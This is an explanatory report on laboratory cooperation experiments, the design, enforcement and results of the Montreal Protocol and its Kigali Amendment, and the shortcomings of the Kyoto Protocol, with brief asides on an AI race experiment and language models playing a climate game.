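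Grading at the end looked more promising. Contributions were 19 percent higher than without a review, and the average risk of catastrophe was 62 percent instead of 84 percent. Players had no choices left when the grades arrived, so any effect must have come from expecting them. The difference in contributions was only borderline statistically significant, and each of the two treatments had ten groups. A drop in risk of 22 percentage points would matter a great deal, but the experiment was too small to establish that it was real.

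A few free riders could do a lot of harm. In the six groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer, an average of 1.66 members per group gave no more than five chips in the first round of contributions, compared with 0.09 in the eleven groups that contributed at least 75. Some players were willing to contribute if others did, but they tended to cut back after seeing someone else give little. Barrett told Inside Climate News in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* that countries want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute". A pledge offers little assurance if countries can break it without penalty.

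### Voting for a trade link

The theory of trade bans suggests another way to provide assurance. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, tested whether players would choose to make trade depend on contributing. The 2019 version of the study describes an experiment with 600 students in groups of five. In the first five rounds, trade was not linked to contributions, and players in the four main treatments contributed between 40 and 46 percent of the time. Before each of the next four sets of five rounds, players voted on whether to introduce the link.

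Under one rule, a single vote could impose the link on the whole group, but nobody had to contribute. Under the other, the link needed enough votes to pass the tipping point, which was three out of five when trade was valuable and four when it was less valuable. Everyone who voted for the link then had to contribute.

When trade was less valuable, every group under the single-vote rule introduced the link at the first opportunity. Players then contributed only 58 percent of the time and earned slightly less than they had without the link. By the final five rounds, three quarters of the groups under each rule had a link. In those groups, contributions reached 100 percent under the binding rule but only 72 percent under the single-vote rule. When trade was more valuable, the rates were closer, at 99 and 94 percent. Groups that tried the link without an agreement rarely recovered from a bad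 start. In 15 of 18 failures, they kept failing or gave up the link.

Part of the binding rule's success was automatic, since people who voted for the link had to contribute. Still, that commitment seems to be what made the rule work. In another treatment, groups needed the same number of votes but the voters made no commitment, and these groups did no better than those under the single-vote rule. Trade in the experiment was also always free when there was no link, so the results could not show whether a failed link might set off a wider trade war.

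### A risky race between two players

In the games so far, players protect themselves by contributing to a common fund. In a technology race, players are tempted to take risks because doing so can put them ahead of a rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired people in a simplified race to develop AI. In each round, both players chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Choosing Unsafe more often made a player more likely to suffer a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. After five rounds, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round.

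The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful. But players were about as likely to choose Unsafe when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had.

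The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe when both had just played Safe, but this difference was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices (*p* = 0.048, against 0.113 without them). The experimenters didn't assign players' positions, which depended on earlier choices, so it is hard to tell how much falling behind contributed to the pattern.

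The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, so the experiment shows people endangering their own winnings to keep up with a rival rather than endangering everyone. If the harm fell partly on others, a self-interested player would have even less reason to hold back.

### From students to states and companies

Most of these players were students, and they played in groups of two to ten for small sums. Participants in the Australian experiment earned an average of $20.15, including $10 for turning up. The success rates are unreliable forecasts for governments, especially since they varied so much between designs. Comparisons between treatments are more useful, because similar people played for similar sums under different rules.

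The experiments also leave out some obstacles that countries face. Players in the pledge experiment could see exactly what the others had given. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that countries express their climate pledges in different terms, which makes their sacrifices hard to compare. They also expect free riding to get worse in larger groups. On the other hand, governments have years to negotiate, and most of these games gave players no way to reward or punish one another.

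In the same Inside Climate News article, the political scientist Jessica Green argues that the main obstacle to climate policy is the political power of the fossil fuel industry, not free riding between countries. These experiments can't settle that dispute, because each player is a student who makes one decision and bears the consequences, with no industries or voters to answer to. Companies have internal conflicts too, between investors, managers and staff.

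Language models don't respond to incentives as people do, which limits their use as stand-ins for people in much larger experiments. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) had five models play Milinski's game, varying the risk of loss from zero to 100 percent. Four of the five contributed roughly an equal share of the target at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, when contributing could only reduce their own payoff. Several models could identify which strategy had the higher payoff at a given risk, but barely changed their contributions. A group of such models may reach the target, but that doesn't show how people would behave, or even how the same models would behave alongside different players.

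The sums in these experiments were small, but multiplying them all by a million would not change what the theory predicts, because the prediction depends on how large the loss is compared with the cost of preventing it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, a loss of €95 instead of €15 would make full cooperation an equilibrium even when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. None of their experiments tested a loss that large relative to the price of a chip, so they don't show that uncertainty about the threshold would prevent cooperation when players could lose nearly everything. Even then, each player would have to expect the others to contribute, and the danger would need to have a threshold, which the dangers from AI may not have.

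## How did the Montreal Protocol end the production of ozone-destroying chemicals?

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Although nobody had yet measured any loss, many American consumers stopped buying spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. Other large producers, including Britain, France, Japan and the Soviet Union, resisted strict rules, and industry kept finding new uses for CFCs in refrigeration, foam and electronics.

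In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and sharing information but did not limit any chemicals. Two months later, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above one of their stations had fallen by more than a third. The cause of this "ozone hole" was still in dispute when governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. At first, 24 countries and the European Community signed it.

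Under the original terms, industrial countries agreed only to halve their consumption of five CFCs by 1999 and to freeze their consumption of three halons, which are used to put out fires. Chlorine would have kept building up in the stratosphere under those terms, but the parties tightened them several times.

| Meeting | Main changes for industrial countries |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | End CFCs and halons by 2000 |
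| Copenhagen, 1992 | End halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996; first limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide |
| Montreal, 1997 | End methyl bromide by 2005; require licences for trade in controlled chemicals |
| Montreal, 2007 | End nearly all use of HCFCs by 2020 |
| Kigali, 2016 | Cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036 |

HCFCs (hydrochlorofluorocarbons) are substitutes for CFCs that do less damage to ozone, and methyl bromide is a pesticide.

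### Limits on production and consumption

The treaty limits how much of a chemical each country produces and consumes. Article 1 defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 consumes 70. A government can find out what a few chemical plants produce, and customs officers can record what crosses the border. Emissions, which the treaty's figures don't measure, are harder to track because they escape from millions of refrigerators, cars and sheets of foam.

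During the negotiations, the European Community wanted to limit production and the United States wanted to limit consumption. If the treaty had limited only production, the producing countries could have supplied their own users first and left importers to bear most of the cut. The importers might then have built their own factories.

Worldwide, imports and exports cancel out, so total consumption equals total production. But while some countries remained outside the treaty, a limit on consumption alone would have left a gap. A member's factories could have made up for lost sales at home by selling to outsiders, and those exports would have lowered the member's consumption on paper. Since 1993, Article 3 has closed this gap by barring countries from subtracting exports to non-parties. If 30 of the 50 tonnes exported in the example went to outsiders, the country's official consumption would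 be 100 tonnes instead of 70.

Article 3 also weights each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a tonne does to the ozone layer compared with a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-12 has a weight of 1, CFC-113 has 0.8 and halon-1301 has 10. The limits apply to groups of chemicals, so cutting 10 tonnes of CFC-12 or 12.5 tonnes of CFC-113 counted equally toward a country's CFC target, and the country could start wherever cuts were cheapest.

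### More time and money for poorer countries

Industrial countries had released most of the CFCs, but a treaty that covered only them would soon have failed. Article 5 applies to developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled chemicals per person each year. China and India together had about 1.9 billion people in 1987. If both had reached that limit, they would have consumed about 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the world used in 1986.

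The treaty gave Article 5 countries the same obligations as everyone else but ten more years to meet them. Their deadline for CFCs became 2010. The delay alone did not persuade China or India, which also wanted help with the cost of switching to other chemicals.

In London in 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund. Under Article 10, industrial countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance for Article 5 countries. The Fund might pay a refrigerator manufacturer to convert its production line, for instance, but it wouldn't buy the company a new factory. In the 100-country example, any payment above 3 would make cutting worthwhile.

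The Fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if additional countries joined the treaty, chiefly China and India, which did so in 1991 and 1992 respectively. Seven industrial and seven developing countries sit on the Fund's executive committee. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can outvote the other.

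Donors to a fund like this are tempted to free ride, as FAO's wildlife models showed. The parties reduce this problem by dividing the bill according to the scale the UN uses for its own budget. No court can make a country pay, but everyone can see which countries haven't paid. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Of this, $360 million will be new contributions and $335 million will come from unspent funds.

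### The ban on trade with outsiders

Article 4 discouraged countries from staying out of the treaty by restricting trade with them. From 1990, members had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from countries that had not joined, and from 1993 they also had to ban exports of these chemicals to them. The article also provided for a ban on importing products from these countries that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country outside the treaty therefore risked losing its suppliers and some of its customers.

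The parties also considered whether to ban products that were made with CFCs but did not contain them. Electronics manufacturers, for example, used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. A customs officer inspecting a finished radio could not tell what had been used to clean its circuit boards, and in 1993 the parties decided that such a ban was not feasible.

Besides these rules, the treaty had a minimum-participation clause. Under Article 16, it would take effect only once at least 11 countries had ratified it and its members accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals. The second condition made it very likely that the biggest markets would have joined before the trade bans began. A country deciding whether to join would then expect to lose a lot of trade by staying out, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's model of a participation tipping point.

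Barrett argues that members never had to use the trade ban to punish anyone, because countries joined instead. But the rules did bind members from 1990. Article 4 allowed trade with a non-party if the other countries agreed that it was already complying, which meant making the same cuts as members and reporting its data. This exception made the ban easier to defend, because a country could avoid it without joining.

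It is hard to tell how many countries joined because of the ban. South Korea, which exported many cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992, shortly before the export ban was due. The timing is consistent with the ban having influenced its decision, but the Fund was also beginning its work and the evidence against CFCs had become much stronger, so money or science may have mattered more.

Article 4 also discourages countries from leaving. Under Article 19, a member may withdraw with a year's notice once it has been bound by the limits for four years. It would then become a non-party, and the remaining members would have to restrict trade with it. Under a treaty that penalizes only members, by contrast, a country can escape the penalties by withdrawing.

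### How the parties tighten the limits

The parties rely on outside experts to tell them what is necessary and what is practical. Article 6 requires them to review the limits at least every four years, using assessments by expert panels. One panel studies the atmosphere, another studies the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) studies alternatives and their cost. TEAP (2026) lists work on stocks of halons, the money the Fund would need for 2027 to 2029, and emissions of the by-product HFC-23. Many of the experts on TEAP's committees come from the industries that use the chemicals, which gives the parties access to technical knowledge but creates possible conflicts of interest.

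Once a chemical is in the treaty, Article 2(9) lets the parties speed up its phase-out through an "adjustment". They must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the Article 5 countries and the other countries voting. An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. In 1992, the parties used this procedure to move the phase-out deadline for CFCs from 2000 to 1996.

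To add a new chemical, the parties have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. This protects governments from having to control chemicals they never discussed. But it also means that countries have to be persuaded to ratify again for each new group of chemicals. Since 1987 the parties have adopted five amendments, and every country eventually ratified the first four.

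Barrett's theory predicts that a treaty with many members will require only shallow cuts, because deeper cuts give countries more reason to stay out. Adjustments partly avoid this problem. Countries joined when the required cuts were fairly small, and a member that disliked a later, deeper cut could escape it only by leaving the whole treaty and facing the trade ban. A government that foresaw this might have refused to join, but adjustments required consensus or a double majority, which gave it some protection.

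### Exemptions

A complete ban may be hard to accept if a few uses have no substitute. Article 2A therefore lets the parties allow some CFC production after the deadline, for uses they agree are essential. In 1992 they decided that a use qualifies only if it has no acceptable alternative and is either necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society. Countries also have to reduce the amount they need and use existing stocks first. Asthma inhalers were the main example. Governments applied for specific quantities for specific years, TEAP reviewed the requests, and the exemptions ended as companies developed inhalers without CFCs.

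The exemption for methyl bromide was looser. Farmers used this gas to sterilize soil, and American farmers lobbied hard to keep it. The parties agreed to allow "critical uses" where the lack of methyl bromide would cause significant market disruption. For 2005, when use in industrial countries was supposed to end, the United States received an exemption for more than a third of what it had consumed in 1991. Its last exemption for strawberry fields was for 2016. The requests shrank over time, but a test based on market disruption gave an organized industry much more room to argue than one based on health and safety.

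### Countries that fall behind

Article 7 requires each party to report its production, imports and exports every year. Article 8 required the parties to create a procedure for dealing with non-compliance, which they adopted provisionally in 1990 and in full in 1992. The Secretariat or another party can refer a case to an Implementation Committee of ten countries. A country can also refer itself if it expects to miss a target despite its best efforts. The committee then makes recommendations to the annual meeting of the parties, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including its rights to trade and receive money.

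Russia was the most important early case. In 1995 it told the other parties that it could not stop using CFCs by the 1996 deadline because its economy had shrunk drastically since the Soviet Union collapsed. The parties supported international funding for Russia but also asked it to supply better data and restrict its exports of the chemicals. Russia did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund, so most of the money came from another international fund and individual donor countries. Russia stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000, about five years late.

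The outcome was better than in Barrett's model of punishment, where the other countries threaten to resume polluting. Restricting Russian exports protected the other members from cheap CFCs, so they had their own reason to insist on the restrictions. But the procedure depended on Russia admitting the problem, and it would be much less useful if a government hid illegal production or didn't know about it.

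### Unreported CFC-11

That problem arose in the 2010s with CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make foam insulation. Governments reported that production for uses covered by the limits had fallen to almost nothing by 2010. Old foam still released some of the gas, but those emissions should have declined as the foam aged.

Scientists can estimate global emissions of CFC-11 without inspecting any factories. They know roughly how quickly sunlight in the stratosphere destroys it and can measure how much remains in the atmosphere. In round numbers, if 100,000 tonnes are destroyed in a year but the total in the atmosphere falls by only 35,000, people must have released the other 65,000.

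In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that since 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 had fallen only about half as fast as in the previous decade. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, air carrying extra CFC-11 also contained other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Montzka's team doubted that old foam could explain the increase and concluded that someone was probably making the chemical again.

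Two months later, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had told its investigators they used CFC-11 to make foam. Cost was one of their main reasons. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, and models of wind patterns, to work out where the gas was coming from. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That rise accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Too few stations were close enough to other industrial regions for scientists to trace the rest.

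Chinese authorities inspected foam companies and closed illegal plants. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. Both global emissions and those from eastern China returned to roughly their 2008 to 2012 levels. But some of the illegally made CFC-11 remains in foam and will leak out over decades.

The episode shows that violations can be found and stopped without international inspectors. But the figures that governments reported showed nothing wrong, so the discovery depended on atmospheric research and came about five years after emissions began to rise. It also helped that the factories were near monitoring stations. Otherwise, scientists would have known that someone was producing CFC-11 but might not have known where. Public evidence and diplomatic pressure seem to have mattered more in this case than the formal non-compliance procedure.

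### Results

The original treaty has been ratified by 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. According to the Ozone Secretariat, 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out in the uses that the treaty controls. Their levels in the atmosphere fall much more slowly because the gases last so long. WMO reports that levels in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen since about 2000 by around a third relative to their level before the ozone hole.

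The size of the hole in any single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), and its greatest shortfall in ozone was more than 25 percent smaller than the 1990 to 2010 average. The 2026 hole was unusually large, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. NOAA quotes an estimate by the NASA scientist Paul Newman that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their peak level of 2000.

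The parties' scientific panel has published the executive summary of its next assessment, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the full report for release at the end of the year. The 2022 assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level between about 2040 and 2066, depending on the region. The evidence of recovery so far is strongest in the Antarctic. The scientists had low confidence in the limited signs of recovery elsewhere, according to NOAA's version of the 2022 assessment.

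The atmospheric scientist Laura Revell told Axios, in *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025), that if emissions had continued at the rate of the 1970s and early 1980s, they would have destroyed almost the entire ozone layer by the middle of this century. The US Environmental Protection Agency has estimated that the treaty will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

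The treaty also slowed global warming, because CFCs trap heat. In 2021 Paul Young and colleagues estimated that the treaty would prevent about 2.5 °C of warming by 2100. About 1.7 °C of this comes from avoiding the heat that the gases would have trapped. The rest comes from protecting plants, which absorb less carbon dioxide when ultraviolet radiation damages them. But this estimate compares the real world with one in which CFC use keeps growing for decades. If governments and companies would have abandoned some CFCs without a treaty, the treaty's own effect is smaller.

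### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

Replacing CFCs with HFCs created a new problem, because many HFCs trap a great deal of heat. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Without further action, annual HFC emissions would have risen from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050.

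In 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controlling HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. The idea was awkward because these gases do not destroy ozone, and the climate treaties already covered their emissions. But HFCs had many of the same uses as CFCs, and the protocol already had rules, experts and a fund for replacing such chemicals. The parties justified the step legally by citing the Vienna Convention's references to health, the environment and changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer.

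The parties agreed on the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, after seven years of talks. It reduces HFCs without eliminating them, on a schedule that depends on a country's circumstances.

| Countries | Limits begin | Final cut from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial countries | 2019 | 85 percent by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 | 80 percent by 2045 |
| Second group of developing countries, including India and Saudi Arabia | 2028 | 85 percent by 2047 |

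By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment. The Ozone Secretariat reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties have met their first targets. The Fund has approved plans for 91 countries, at a cost of $174.5 million. From 2033, the amendment bans trade in HFCs with countries that have not ratified it, which now number 23. The late date gave countries many years to join, but it also means the trade ban has not yet been tested for HFCs.

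If countries comply, the amendment should avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100, according to the 2022 assessment, which didn't count HFC-23. The Ozone Secretariat also cites up to 1 °C, but that figure includes the benefit of more energy-efficient cooling equipment, which the amendment doesn't require.

### Remaining gaps

Article 1 excludes chemicals that factories use up entirely as feedstocks, or ingredients for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that this exemption assumed only 0.5 percent of production would escape and that production would decline. The study instead found that emissions are typically 3.6 percent of production and that feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, according to the trade publication Refindustry. Emissions are therefore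 about 19 times as high as they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and 0.5 percent had escaped.

The study projects that on the present course, the ozone layer at middle latitudes will recover to its 1980 benchmark in 2073. Reducing leaks to 0.5 percent, the level that negotiators originally assumed, would bring the date forward to 2066, and eliminating them would bring it forward only one more year. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) gives an earlier date, around 2040 for most of the world, so the two studies probably measure recovery differently, and the seven-year gap between scenarios is more informative than the dates. The assessment estimated that eliminating feedstock emissions would advance a related measure, based on chlorine and bromine, by almost four years. Since most of the possible gain comes from reducing leaks to 0.5 percent, the parties could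 achieve it without banning feedstocks, some of which are used to make the newer refrigerants that are replacing HFCs.

HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, presents a similar difficulty. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to destroy it as far as practicable, but the atmosphere contains more of it than their reports can account for. The parties responded at their November 2026 meeting by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking the scientific panel for more analysis.

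The limits on production and consumption also do not cover the chemicals already in equipment. Halons, CFCs and HFCs can escape when someone repairs or scraps an old machine, even if every factory has stopped making them. The Fund is helping 127 developing countries list these stocks and plan how to collect and destroy them. The treaty still does not cover nitrous oxide, which also damages ozone and comes largely from farming.

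Detecting future violations will depend on instruments that the treaty does not guarantee. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the world is losing its ability to track long-term ozone recovery. The parties have discussed building monitoring stations in regions that have few, especially in the Global South. In November 2026 they could not agree on how these stations would operate in host countries, and they postponed a decision on new measures against illegal trade until at least 2027.

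## Why have the climate treaties fallen short?

In 1988, a year after governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a conference in Toronto called for the world to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent by 2005. By 2004, emissions had risen 32 percent. Barrett observes that because the target applied to the whole world, no one in particular was responsible for meeting it. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to make the same cut at home, but none of them did. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy, on condition that other rich countries adopted it too. They refused, and the Community dropped the idea.

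The Framework Convention of that year didn't limit anyone's emissions. The Kyoto Protocol was the first climate treaty to do so.

### Limits, trading and credits

In December 1997 negotiators in Kyoto gave each industrial country a limit on its total emissions from 2008 to 2012. The limits covered six greenhouse gases, converted into equivalent amounts of carbon dioxide. On average they were about 5 percent below the 1990 level. The Europeans had offered to cut their emissions by 15 percent if other rich countries would do the same, but they settled for 8. The United States accepted a cut of 7 percent and Japan a cut of 6. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 level, and Australia could emit 8 percent more. Developing countries had no limits. Supporters expected later treaties to tighten the limits and eventually extend them to all countries.

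Each industrial country received allowances equal to its limit, and it could sell any it didn't need. Suppose one country would pay €50 a tonne for its last 10 tonnes of cuts, while another could cut an extra 10 tonnes for €10 a tonne. If the second country makes those cuts and sells the first its spare allowances for €30 a tonne, each country is €200 better off and total emissions stay the same.

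A country could also earn credits from projects abroad. The Clean Development Mechanism covered projects in developing countries, and a smaller scheme called Joint Implementation covered projects in other industrial countries. If an Indian wind farm, for instance, replaces coal power and avoids 100 tonnes of emissions, it earns 100 credits, and a Japanese buyer may then emit 100 tonnes more. Total emissions are unchanged only if the wind farm would not have been built without the credits. If someone would have built it anyway, the trade adds 100 tonnes to the atmosphere, because India has no limit that would force a cut elsewhere.

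Barrett also criticizes Kyoto's five-year limits, because a coal plant lasts 40 or 50 years and a limit that short gives its owners little reason to build something else. He thinks putting all six gases under one limit was another mistake. It let countries start with the cheapest cuts, but it tied the industrial gases, which a treaty like Montreal could have controlled, to carbon dioxide, which is much harder to control. The Kigali Amendment later gave HFCs, which are among those industrial gases, separate limits of the kind he had in mind.

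### The United States stays out

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto meeting, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without requiring developing countries to limit theirs in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

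The United States worried, among other things, about leakage, in which production and its emissions move to countries without limits. But according to Barrett, China, India and other developing countries joined only because the protocol didn't require them to cut emissions. No version of the treaty could satisfy both sides unless someone offered developing countries more time and money, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol had done.

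The Kyoto Protocol's minimum-participation clause required 55 members for the treaty to take effect, including industrial countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 percent and Russia for about 17 percent. Without both, the rest could reach only 47 percent, so once the United States refused to join, Russia had a veto. Russia ratified in late 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. Kyoto had no trade ban like Montreal's, so the clause gave the United States no reason to join.

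### Surplus allowances

Barrett compares each country's limit with its emissions in 2005, three years before the limits began to apply. The figures show changes since 1990 or another agreed base year and leave out forests and land use.

| Country | Limit for 2008–2012 | Emissions in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| United States (never ratified) | −7% | +16% |
| Canada | −6% | +25% |
| Japan | −6% | +7% |
| Spain | +15% | +53% |
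| Germany | −21% | −18% |
| United Kingdom | −12.5% | −15% |
| Russia | 0% | −29% |
| Ukraine | 0% | −55% |

The Kyoto Protocol held the 15 countries then in the European Union to a joint emissions limit of 8 percent below 1990 levels. The individual targets for Spain, Germany and the United Kingdom came from a deal among those 15 countries.

Russian and Ukrainian emissions had collapsed with the Soviet economy years before the Kyoto meeting, so both countries had far more allowances than they needed. Critics called this surplus "hot air". If Russia sold Japan 10 tonnes of its surplus, Japan could emit 10 tonnes more while Russia emitted no less, and both would still comply. Barrett regards the surplus as a concession needed to get these countries to join. The Montreal Protocol also paid countries to take part, but its money went to converting factories.

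Most of the surplus went unused, partly because the EU barred companies from using it in its own carbon market. But companies could use Joint Implementation credits there, and Russia and Ukraine had so many spare allowances that they lost nothing by issuing generous credits. Anja Kollmuss, Lambert Schneider and Vladyslav Zhezherin concluded in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (2015) that about three quarters of the credits might not represent real reductions, and estimated that the scheme had allowed about 600 million tonnes of extra emissions.

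### Paying factories to destroy HFC-23

Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism gave factories a reason to make more of the refrigerant HCFC-22, which damages the ozone layer, so that they could earn credits for destroying its by-product, HFC-23. Destroying a tonne of HFC-23 counted as much as avoiding 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a factory could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. Barrett cites calculations by the lawyer Michael Wara that the HFC-23 credits were worth about €4.7 billion, although destroying the gas would have cost less than €100 million.

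The mechanism's rules limited credits to existing plants and capped the amount of waste that could earn them, which reduced this incentive but didn't eliminate it. Joint Implementation had weaker safeguards, and in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (2015), Schneider and Kollmuss found that plants in that program produced waste gases at unprecedented rates once they could earn credits for destroying them. The EU stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013.

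In *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, Martin Cames and colleagues (2016) judged that 85 percent of the projects they examined were unlikely to have produced the extra reductions they claimed, and that only 2 percent were very likely to have done so. The exact shares are uncertain because they depend on what would have happened without the credits, but even a much lower share of doubtful projects would have weakened the limits considerably.

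### Why the penalty had no force

In 2001 the parties agreed that a country exceeding its limit would have to make up the difference in the next period, plus 30 percent. If it emitted 100 tonnes too much, its next limit would be 130 tonnes lower.

Barrett shows why this penalty was no threat. The parties had not yet set the limits for the next period, and no limit could bind a country that hadn't accepted it. Suppose a country would have agreed to a limit of 1,000 tonnes but must now deduct 130 as a penalty. It can insist on a limit of 1,130, which the deduction brings back to 1,000. It could also accept the lower limit, miss it again and carry the penalty forward indefinitely, or decline to take part in the next period. The protocol also said that penalties could be binding only if members adopted them by amendment, which they never did.

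The other members could also stop a country in breach from selling allowances. But if that country was a big seller, this would raise the price for every country buying them. Suspending a big buyer would lower the price and hurt sellers. Either way, the punishment would hurt some of the countries imposing it, so Barrett doubts that they would have imposed it in the cases that mattered most.

Canada left the Kyoto Protocol instead of using any of these escape routes. It had ratified in 2002, but by 2005 its emissions were 25 percent above the 1990 level and the government expected to miss its target by a wide margin. In December 2011 it gave notice that it was withdrawing. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that complying would mean spending about C$14 billion on credits from other countries. The withdrawal took effect without penalty on 15 December 2012, two weeks before the end of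 the period and long before anyone would have checked whether Canada had met its limit.

Even fewer countries accepted a second set of limits, for 2013 to 2020. Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined, and the amendment containing the limits took effect only on 31 December 2020, the day they expired.

### Nearly everyone complied

But Canada was an exception. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen, 2016) shows from the final accounts that all 36 countries that took a full part complied. Only nine, including Japan, Spain and Switzerland, emitted more than their limits, and they made up the difference with allowances and credits. Together, the 36 emitted an average of 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their limits.

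Much of that margin was hot air, and the recession that began in 2008 also reduced emissions. But the nine countries bought allowances even though the penalty for not doing so was easy to escape, which suggests that some governments keep their promises even when they don't have to. Barrett's models leave out this motive. Still, it wasn't strong enough to keep Canada in the Kyoto Protocol, and it had no effect on the United States, which had not promised anything.

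### Did Kyoto reduce emissions?

Compliance doesn't show that the treaty changed anything, because emissions might have fallen without it. The countries that accepted limits may also have been the ones that already planned to cut emissions, in which case a simple comparison with other countries would overstate the treaty's effect.

In *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012), Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr tried to separate Kyoto's effect from other differences between countries. They used membership of the International Criminal Court to help predict which countries would accept Kyoto limits. Governments that like multilateral treaties tend to join both, but joining a criminal court shouldn't affect a country's emissions in any other way. Using data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007, they estimated that a Kyoto commitment reduced a country's own emissions by about 7 percent.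 But it did not reduce the country's carbon footprint, which also counts the emissions from making its imports and leaves out those from making its exports. If a country cuts 7 tonnes at home but its footprint stays the same, factories abroad must be emitting 7 tonnes more to supply it. Aichele and Felbermayr concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on world emissions.

*Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015) looked at trade between pairs of countries. When the importer had a Kyoto commitment and the exporter did not, the carbon released in making the imported goods was about 8 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

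Nada Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical evidence of a hidden success*, compared each country that had a limit with a combination of countries that had none, chosen to match its emissions before the treaty. Maamoun also found a reduction of about 7 percent. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) used a similar method in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, but looked at the major emitters one by one and found little evidence that the treaty had reduced emissions in any of them.

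The studies disagree on whether Kyoto cut emissions at home, and Maamoun's estimate doesn't address leakage. Aichele and Felbermayr's finding that leakage cancelled the whole cut is less secure than their estimate of the cut. Their data end in 2007, before the limits applied, and cover the years when China's exports were growing fastest, so it is hard to isolate Kyoto's effect on trade. Even without leakage, the effect was small. The countries with limits produced something like a fifth of the world's emissions, so a 7 percent cut would have reduced the total by less than 2 percent. Barrett cites a 2007 study which estimated that the Montreal Protocol had already cut greenhouse gases by four times as much as Kyoto was meant to.

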